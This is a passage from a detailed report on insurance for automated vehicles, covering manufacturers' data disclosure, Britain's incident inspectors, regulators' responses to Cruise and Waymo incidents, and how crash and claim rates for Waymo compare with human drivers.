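Manufacturers' objections concern trade secrets, privacy and cost, and they are stronger for some records than for others. Polly Sayers, a legal adviser at HCR Law, told Insurance Times that some manufacturers may resist disclosure to protect trade secrets or intellectual property. A record that the system was on at 5.42 pm reveals very little about how it works. Time-series data could reveal much more, including how the software responds to what its sensors detect. But insurers need these data most for a recovery claim, and the company asked to supply them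 may be the one the insurer wants to sue. Disclosure to an independent expert under a duty of confidence would be a better way to protect genuine secrets than refusing, though it would add to the cost of a small claim.

The privacy objection is strongest for location. Logging the time and place each time the system was switched on, and keeping the log for 39 months, would create a partial record of someone's journeys. The ABI replies that manufacturers already collect location data for automatic emergency calls and that Germany requires automated vehicles to provide it. That supports recording where a crash happened, but an insurer handling one claim doesn't need the other locations. A rule could require the company to keep the full log and disclose only the entries around the accident.

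The cost and energy use of storage are weak objections to keeping time-stamps. If a car wrote 100 entries a day of 100 bytes each, 39 months of entries would take up about 12 megabytes, the size of a few phone photos. Camera and other sensor data take up far more space. The department expects any retention rule to cover only the data needed to investigate claims fairly and accurately. It has not yet decided whether this includes the sensor data that a recovery claim would use.

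How much must be disclosed therefore depends on how "where necessary" is read. The words could cover only the few facts needed to pay the van driver, or also the evidence needed to recover the money. They also do not specify who decides what is necessary. If the manufacturer decides, an insurer may have to go to court to find out whether it has a case.

The injury lawyers propose that if nobody discloses the data, the law should presume the vehicle was driving itself, and the insurer should have to pay on that basis. This would help the van driver, but the cost would fall first on the insurer, which does not hold the data and may have tried and failed to get them. The presumption would put pressure on the manufacturer to disclose the data only if it also applied in the insurer's recovery claim, and even then the insurer would have to prove a defect or negligence. The lawyers also want injured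 people to have their own right to the data. The van driver would then not have to rely on the insurer he is claiming against.

### What the government has decided

The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026. Five days later Lord Hendy, a transport minister, said in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Motor Insurance* (2026) that the responses would support a future consultation on the proposed regulations. By 28 July the government had not published a formal response, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

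In the meantime, ministers brought in the passenger permits and consulted on the draft safety principles. They also made rules restricting the use of words such as "driverless" in advertising, which start in January 2027. But by late July they had not decided whether manufacturers must disclose data to insurers, which data such a duty would cover or how long companies must keep the data. GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reported that the government planned a further consultation in the second half of 2026, once it had drafted the new framework.

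A duty to share information could arrive sooner for driverless taxis. As the ABI notes, the 2024 Act allows a passenger permit to include conditions about sharing information with private businesses, including insurers. The government could therefore test a disclosure rule on a few fleets before applying it to every authorised vehicle.

### Data for claims and data for pricing

The rules under discussion would help insurers much more with settling claims than with setting premiums. An insurer settling a claim needs a detailed record of one car over less than a minute. To set premiums, it needs to know how far the system drove, on what kinds of road and with which version of the software. This data can be less detailed, but it has to cover many more cars, including all those that never crashed.

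In an invented example, an insurer covers 10,000 cars that can drive themselves on some roads. Together they travel 80 million miles a year and have 80 crashes. The insurer obtains the time-stamps for each crash and finds that the system was driving in 20 and a person in 60. It still cannot tell which is safer, because it does not know how many of the miles each drove.

If the system drove 40 million miles: 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 crashes per million miles, against 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 for people

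If the system drove 10 million miles: 20 ÷ 10 = 2.0 crashes per million miles, against 60 ÷ 70 = 0.86 for people

The same 80 crash records could come from a system three times as safe as the human drivers or from one more than twice as dangerous. The missing information is the system's share of the driving. Each car logs when its system starts and stops driving, so the insurer could estimate that share with the logs from all 10,000 cars. But a duty to disclose data where necessary to decide claims would give the insurer records only from cars involved in claims.

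The department treats pricing as a separate question. It asked for evidence on whether to require data sharing for purposes beyond liability for crashes directly involving an automated vehicle, and gave risk modelling and pricing policies as one possible use. Privacy law makes sharing for pricing harder, because it is more difficult to justify collecting data about thousands of customers who have made no claim than the record of one accident. The 2024 Act also requires rules on sharing to specify the purpose, and makes it a crime to share information for an unauthorised one. An insurer that received crash data only to settle a claim might therefore not be free to use them in its pricing.

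Insurers have pressed less hard for underwriting data than for claims data. The ABI calls data for underwriting a "separate issue" and expects some insurers to make their own agreements with manufacturers. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that works for insurers, endorsed the ABI's position in its March 2026 response to the call for evidence and recommended strict limits on requests that go beyond liability. In *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?* (2026), Pete Allchorne, who heads the firm's strategic advisory team, also urged insurers to avoid asking for more than core data sets where possible. This caution makes sense in a negotiation, because manufacturers will find a modest request harder to refuse, but insurers could get the data they ask for and still be unable to calculate a crash rate.

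Reporting rules written for regulators could supply some of the missing data. DAC Beachcroft proposed that operators of driverless vehicles report all their miles, broken down by the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, along with incidents and near misses. It also wanted the public register of authorised vehicles to include software versions. An insurer could then compare crashes before and after an update, if it knew when each car had installed the update. If the regulator published the mileage figures, every insurer could use them without needing to see individual customers' journeys.

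Until then, insurers' access to vehicle records will depend on who buys the policy. An insurer covering a driverless taxi fleet can refuse to quote until the operator supplies its mileage and software history. For a private car, the manufacturer holds these records, not the buyer, and it can choose which insurers to share them with and on what terms.

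## Investigating crashes and acting on the findings

Insurers, police and safety investigators may all want a vehicle's records after a crash. In the motorway example, the owner's insurer needs them to decide whom it must pay. The police need them to establish whether anyone broke the law. A safety investigator wants to know why the car braked so late, so that other cars running the same software don't do the same.

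Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, when it braked for a child but still hit them, causing minor injuries. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reported the police view that the child had entered the road away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. If that is right, an insurer might owe the family less. Whether the taxi should have been going more slowly near a school is a separate question for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

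The federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, can demand information from a company and oversee recalls across the United States. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict or suspend a company's permit to run driverless cars in the state.

### Britain's safety inspectors

Part 3 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a similar investigator for Britain. The Secretary of State must appoint at least one civil servant as an inspector of automated vehicle incidents. The inspector's main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised vehicles. The role does not include establishing blame or liability.

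Inspectors can investigate an incident that could have caused damage even if it caused none, so they could study near misses for which an insurer would pay nothing. The Department for Transport says they can investigate a vehicle without presuming it was at fault.

An inspector can require anyone to hand over information and can forbid them to touch or alter evidence. With a warrant, inspectors can search premises, operate the computers there and seize equipment. They can do so without a warrant if the matter is urgent and waiting would undermine the investigation. They can also require the police to share evidence or to let inspectors interview a witness or suspect first. Anyone who obstructs an inspector or knowingly gives a false answer faces up to two years in prison. The department expects inspectors to use compulsion only when cooperation fails.

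The Act also limits how inspectors can share and use evidence, since people are more likely to speak openly if their answers will not be used to punish them. An inspector who discloses information, or uses it for a purpose other than the one they obtained it for, commits a crime unless the law authorises it or the supplier of the information consented. The department also plans a firewall between the inspectors and the regulator that will enforce the safety rules, so the regulator will have to collect its own evidence.

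An inspector might find out why the car in the motorway example braked late, which the insurer needs to know for its recovery claim. But the insurer could not get the inspector's file simply by asking. It would have to rely on the inspector's report, which can include findings from which a reader could infer blame but is not allowed to give an opinion on it.

The Act leaves ministers to decide, in later regulations, whether inspectors must publish their reports and whether courts can consider them. In 2014 the Court of Appeal in London let the family of a passenger killed in a light aircraft use an air accident report in their claim against the pilot, but US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of claims for damages. If ministers follow the British precedent, a public investigation could save insurers some of the expert costs that make recovery uneconomic, though companies might then tell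 inspectors less.

In December 2025 the department was still asking what skills the inspectors would need and who should oversee them. It plans to model them on Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigators, whose recommendations are not binding. The inspectors' powers cover only incidents involving authorised vehicles, and the government has not authorised any, so for now they would have nothing to investigate. Their powers do not cover the supervised cars that Uber and Wayve run in London. Evidence about how investigations change a company's conduct therefore has to come from the United States.

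### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The taxi therefore tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

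Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV's announcement of its suspension order, the video Cruise showed them ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise responded that it had shown the full video.

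In findings published in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time of the meetings, but the staff who attended relied on the video to show it and did not describe it. The two accounts conflict over which footage the DMV saw, but they agree that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging.

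Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A bad internet connection cannot explain that omission. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive anyone. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Anyone assessing a company should therefore be cautious about an inquiry the company commissioned into itself.

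| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Immediate suspension of Cruise's permits to test without drivers and to serve the public |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA, by consent order | $1.5 million and at least two years of closer reporting |
| 14 November 2024 | US Justice Department, by deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 and three years of conditions, after which prosecutors would drop the charge |

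The fines total about $2.1 million. According to press reports, Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million to $12 million. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road long before it paid any of the fines. The DMV suspended the permits 22 days after the crash, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in other states, although California's order did not apply there.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to this kind of collision, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension may not be why the business ended.

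### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update released in August 2025, which changed how its taxis predicted other road users' behaviour. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until it has finished loading. Waymo's taxis were also designed to avoid blocking buses. After the update, a taxi would sometimes stop for a school bus, then drive past it because the software classified the taxi as blocking the bus.

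Waymo gave the dates in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report of a taxi driving around a bus while children were getting off. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided to issue a recall on 2 December and filed the report eight days later. It knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

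Waymo therefore finished the repair eight weeks after the first known case and before the recall. Waymo owned every affected vehicle, so it had no other owners to notify. The recall still had some value because it made the cause public and gave NHTSA a dated claim of repair to check. Waymo's engineers were studying a rise in these incidents in October, the same month that NHTSA began asking questions, so the dates do not show what prompted the fix.

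The violations continued after the November update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo taxi stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. The update had changed the software's priorities, but it could not correct a false answer from a person. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported a further case on 25 March.

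NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, on 9 November 2026 to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That may reflect better driving, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not see every violation.

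The NTSB may take much longer to reach its conclusions. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months. An insurer that renews a policy every year would have to set at least one premium before the report came out, and Waymo may have replaced the software several times by the time it did.

### California's freeway ban

Waymo had already updated its software once to fix a problem with freeway driving when California banned its driverless cars from freeways. In April 2026, six of its taxis drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction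 zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three taxis entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

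The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, where the DMV has no authority. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision. Waymo's cars can still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

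Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other taxis that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reported at the end of the month that Waymo had solved one problem before filing and was still working on a remedy for the other. To address the closed-lane problem, Waymo was keeping its taxis off freeways, which the DMV had already required in California.

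The autumn closed-lane incidents suggest that a completed recall should not be treated as proof of repair. Waymo had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June, but the incidents it counted in its next recall began about three months later. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

### Permits, recalls, courts and insurers

Once a regulator had lost confidence in a company, its power over permits was the fastest way to change the company's conduct. The DMV acted against Cruise 11 days after receiving the full video, and against Waymo six days after the Burlingame incident. It did not have to wait for an injury claim or for a court to assign blame, and it could limit the restriction to the kind of driving that had gone wrong. Under California's 2026 rules, emergency officials can give a company two minutes to direct its fleet away from an area. A company that fails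 to comply risks restrictions or suspension, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

Britain's equivalent would cover the whole country. The Secretary of State will be able to suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while officials investigate. One ground for suspension is a traffic infraction, which can include ignoring a police officer's direction that the car's equipment could reasonably be expected to receive. A company that misleads regulators about safety can also be prosecuted.

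Cruise was prosecuted 13 months after the crash, when it no longer had a driverless taxi service to correct. The main use of such a prosecution is to deter other companies from filing false reports, and one case can't show how well it does that. The threat of penalties also gives companies some reason to answer regulators' questions. NHTSA warned Waymo that it could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million, if it didn't fully answer the agency's questions about school buses.

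A lawsuit needs someone who has suffered a loss. The woman dragged by Cruise's taxi had a large claim, but when a taxi passes a school bus without hitting anyone, usually nobody has damages to recover.

Nothing public suggests that an insurer changed what either company did. Waymo attributes the school-bus and spring freeway decisions to its own safety committees and safety board. The NTSB named Waymo and the school district as parties to its Austin investigation, but no insurer. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for property damage claims, legal claims and lawsuits, but not for anything about its insurance. Insurance contracts are confidential, so an insurer may have pressed for changes in private. California also lets companies bear their own losses, so perhaps no outside insurer had much at stake.

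Another explanation is that the incidents probably produced few or no claims, since Waymo reported no collisions in its school-bus recall or its autumn closed-lane incidents. A premium based only on past claims would hardly have changed, even though the incidents were serious enough for a state to ban the cars from its freeways. To act sooner, an insurer would have to track citations, near misses and recall notices as well as claims, and its policy would have to give it the right to respond to them.

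### From incidents to rates

These records would help an underwriter judge a company because they show what caused a failure, how long the company took to fix it and, where another source exists, whether the company told the truth about it. They don't show how often the system fails. Schools in Austin recorded 19 school-bus violations by Waymo taxis, and schools in Atlanta reported six. Those 25 violations would mean one failure in every 200 encounters if the taxis had met 5,000 stopped buses in those cities, but one in 20,000 if they had met 500,000.

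NHTSA asked Waymo for that missing figure, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. A fair judgment also requires the same figure for human drivers, who often fail to stop for school buses. In the Austin incident of 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

Even the number of recorded violations depends on how closely the vehicles are monitored. The bus in Austin had cameras that photographed vehicles failing to stop for it. A school district without such cameras would record fewer violations by taxis that drove the same way.

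## Counting crashes, claims and miles

Calculating a crash rate requires a count of miles, just as interpreting the school-bus violations required a count of buses. Among American driverless taxi companies, only Waymo has published usable mileage figures. Researchers have combined these with insurance claims, crash reports to NHTSA and police records to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo did better in all of these comparisons, but the size of its advantage depends on which events the researchers counted.

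### One collision in three records

A liability claim is a demand for payment from someone who says the insured vehicle hurt them or damaged their property. Claims therefore tend to follow crashes that may be the insured's fault. The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA regardless of fault. Police records also include crashes regardless of fault, but only those that someone reports to the police.

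Suppose a driver rolls into the back of a stopped driverless taxi at 3 mph, scratching its bumper and breaking a $5,000 sensor. The taxi company must report the crash to NHTSA because of the cost of the damage. Its liability insurer receives no claim, because the other driver was at fault. If the taxi had been an ordinary car with a scratched bumper, the two drivers would probably not have called the police. The crash therefore appears in NHTSA's files but may not appear in liability claims or police reports. If the taxi had instead turned across a cyclist's path and broken the cyclist's leg, the crash would probably appear in all three.

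| Record | Who creates it | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Liability claim | The person seeking payment, through the insurer | Crashes that were someone else's fault, and damage that people settle privately |
| Standing General Order report | The vehicle's manufacturer or operator | Since June 2025, slight damage when another vehicle hit the automated one |
| Police report | The police, usually after a call from someone involved | Minor crashes, and many serious enough to report |

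Police records miss around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Some drivers don't report crashes because they want to avoid a higher premium. A driverless taxi company has more reason to report them, because hiding a crash could harm it far more than reporting one.

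Researchers can also go wrong by comparing the number of a fleet's vehicles that crash with the number of crashes nationally. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo points out that a fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the 3.3. Compared with the 1.9, a fleet that drove like the average person would look about 75% worse.

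### What companies must report to NHTSA

The Standing General Order, issued in 2021, applies to companies that make automated driving systems, vehicles equipped with them, or the more advanced driver assistance systems, and to companies that operate automated vehicles. The order names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026).

NHTSA's current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), require a company to report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting by having the system hand over control just before impact. The order also covers crashes that the automated vehicle contributed to, or allegedly contributed to, without touching anything.

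The company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed. For automated vehicles, the same deadline applies if a tow truck took any vehicle away. The company must report less serious crashes involving automated vehicles by the 15th of the following month if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. It must also report crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

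These thresholds took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report automated vehicles' crashes however slight the damage, and several companies often reported the same crash. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules alone. The rules also change the mix of reported crashes. If another car bumps into a driverless taxi and causes $800 of damage, the company no longer has to report it, but it must still report the same damage if the taxi hit the car. Automated vehicles will therefore seem to hit others more often in the newer files, even if they drive as before.

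NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of automated-driving crashes a year, which it collects to find defects that may need a recall. Its reporting order does not require companies to say how far their fleets drive, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated driving system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. An underwriter comparing crashes before and after a software update might find the version missing.

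AAMVA, the association of state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, said the order is the only mandatory way NHTSA now gets timely data on incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order. It received 14 and decided in May to keep the order in its current form.

### Waymo's insurance claims

Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) compares liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with the record of human drivers. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, supplied the human record, which covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. At the human rate, the same distance would have produced 78 claims for property damage and 26 for injury. Waymo had nine and two, or 88% and 92% fewer.

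Modern safety equipment explains little of the gap. When the researchers compared Waymo only with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, many of which brake automatically in an emergency, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

The human benchmark is less certain than Waymo's own mileage, because insurers often have to estimate how far private cars travel. In an earlier, smaller comparison, Swiss Re used claims on private cars in the zip codes where Waymo operated, along with estimates of their owners' annual mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) warned that those estimates might be inaccurate. A moderate error would not change the larger study's conclusion. If the human drivers in that study had driven 20% further than Swiss Re thought, expected injury claims would fall from 26 to about 22, and Waymo's two claims would still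 be 91% fewer.

The small number of claims leaves more room for error. A fleet that averages five injury claims per 25.3 million miles over the long run will sometimes have only two by chance. Statisticians usually describe such counts with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count for a given average. For an observed count of two, the 95% interval runs from the average at which two or more claims would occur only 2.5% of the time to the average at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

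Upper limit: 7.2 claims, and 1 − 7.2 ÷ 26 = 72% fewer than human drivers

Lower limit: 0.24 claims, and 1 − 0.24 ÷ 26 = 99% fewer

This calculation treats the 26 expected claims as exact. The data fit a fleet with a hundredth of the human frequency of injury claims, or one with more than a quarter of it. Both would be much safer than human drivers, but an insurer has to choose a price, and the second fleet would be expected to produce thirty times as many claims as the first. The nine property claims give a narrower range, a reduction of 78% to 95%.

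Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results. Each could end in a large payment or in none, so the study estimates claim frequency but not severity, and calculating a pure premium requires both. More claims could also have arrived later, because most of the miles in the study were recent and injured people can take years to claim. Waymo had driven only about 10 million driverless miles before 2024. Two more injury claims would lower the 92% reduction to 85%.

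Staff at Waymo and Swiss Re wrote the study, including Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance. Gode told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay some of them for reasons other than responsibility. Waymo benefits from a favourable result, and Swiss Re, a reinsurer, may hope to sell cover to the new industry. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because insurers' claims files are private.

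### Crashes that people would report to the police

The IIHS used public crash records instead. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then discarded about a quarter of these because the vehicle was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or nothing that counts as a crash had happened. In one discarded incident, a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

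They read the companies' descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They judged that such a person would have reported 80 and might have reported another 79. They counted both groups, which, if anything, makes the automated vehicles look worse. Waymo vehicles were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

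The figures for human drivers came from police-reported crashes and government estimates of mileage in the same urban areas. They excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless taxis did not yet operate.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
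| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. The overall human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive most, whereas Waymo did nearly a third of its driving in San Francisco. This difference has little effect on the estimate. At each city's human rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes, and Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

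The figures for single cities are much less certain. Austin's two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times it, so they are not evidence that Waymo drove worse there. San Francisco's 25 crashes are consistent with a reduction of between about 4% and 58%. The larger gap in Phoenix may be partly due to Arizona's lower threshold for reporting damage to the police, which was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

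Claims fell further than crashes, and who caused the crashes helps explain why. Teoh and colleagues judged that the taxi was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's taxis ran into the back of another car 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. When a taxi is hit from behind, the other car's insurer usually pays, so a low liability premium can be right for a fleet that other drivers still hit fairly often.

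No one died in any of the crashes, but 50 million miles is too short a distance for that to be strong evidence. Human drivers in these cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. The record therefore provides the least evidence about crashes that cause death or lifelong injury, which could lead to some of an insurer's largest claims.

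Cruise's driverless taxis had 41 crashes that met the same standard, 38 of them in 2023. Cruise never published comparable mileage, so nobody can calculate its crash rate from public data or tell whether it was higher or lower than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues therefore had to leave Cruise out of the comparison with human drivers, along with every other company except Waymo. Their 68% result is for Waymo's system on the streets where it then drove, and an insurer should not apply it to a competitor.

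### Waymo's own figures

Waymo updates its own comparison as NHTSA releases new crash reports. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
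| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The serious-injury figure represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected under Waymo's benchmark. The IIHS study included two crashes in Austin. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there and reports an injury-crash rate 84% below the human rate.

The human benchmark is the most debatable part of the comparison. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers never reach police records, and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Some adjustment is reasonable because people do leave crashes unreported, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city.

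Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be denser and to have more crashes. The effect is greatest in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise their figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference is probably because their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places where Waymo's taxis did not drive. Waymo's method is better for comparing its taxis with people driving on the same streets, but it depends on a more complicated model. Teoh and colleagues used a cruder area that other researchers can easily reproduce.

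The comparison leaves out some risks that an insurer would cover. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so it cannot show how the taxis compare with human drivers there. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. But an insurer might still have to pay if a taxi forced another car off the road without touching it.

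Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against NHTSA's files, since Waymo publishes the report number of each crash it counts, but they have to rely on the company for the miles. If Waymo overstated its mileage by 10%, its true crash rates would be 10% higher than the published ones. That would only lower an 82% reduction to about 80%, but the error would matter more to an insurer charging by the mile.

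### Faults in the crash reports

Without mileage data, researchers cannot calculate most companies' crash rates, but they can study what kinds of crashes the vehicles have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines 2,450 incidents from every company that files automated-driving reports. Jang used a language model to sort the written descriptions into the crash types that NHTSA uses for human drivers, then compared the crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. These are shares of each group's crashes, so they do not show which group crashes more often.

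The study is at least as useful to an underwriter for the problems it found in the reports. One is that companies describe driverless operation differently. In the form's field for the driver or operator, Waymo enters "None" for a driverless taxi, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" gives 456 driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Including vehicles with a remote operator adds 120 crashes, all from other companies, but the form does not distinguish remote steering from remote advice, so a person may have been steering some of those vehicles.

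Tows are another problem, because many analysts treat them as a sign of serious damage. In 791 crashes a truck towed only the automated vehicle, and in 159 it towed the other party's. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, since the automated vehicle was more often standing still when something hit it. Jang attributes it to fleet operators, which collect any vehicle that cannot keep driving itself, even if it is barely dented. When every tow was counted as serious, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

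The written descriptions are the least reliable part of the reports, and companies write them about their own crashes. In at least 237 of the 512 incidents where another field on the form named a police agency, the description never mentioned the police. Descriptions also left out airbags in at least 20 of 112 crashes where one had deployed, and injuries in at least 18 of 241 where someone was hurt. The wording may also affect who seems responsible. In 26 crashes, the fields recording which parts of the vehicles touched indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The language model, using only the descriptions, identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Some of those errors may come from the model rather than the descriptions, but Jang found that its classifications tended to follow the company's account of the crash.

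These omissions bear on the IIHS result, since Teoh and colleagues relied on the same descriptions. They counted any crash for which the form recorded an airbag deployment, even if the description left it out. They had no such rule for police involvement, and police were involved in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report. Driverless Waymo taxis had 308 of these minor crashes. If police were involved in 16% of those, and all the crashes with police involvement belonged in the count, the total would rise from 64 to about 113. Waymo's rate would then be 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. Counting all of them is a severe test, because people may well call the police about a driverless taxi after a bump they would otherwise ignore.

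A smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones caused an injury, and Jang estimates that empty taxis account for about 42% of that gap. About half of the driverless vehicles in these crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people were there to get hurt. This saves an insurer money as long as the taxis keep driving empty, but the saving could disappear if the operator filled them with passengers, even if the software drove no worse.

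### How much compulsory insurance contributed

Insurance law did not produce most of these data. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes under vehicle safety law and can fine those that don't. Police records exist because of traffic law. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and could stop.

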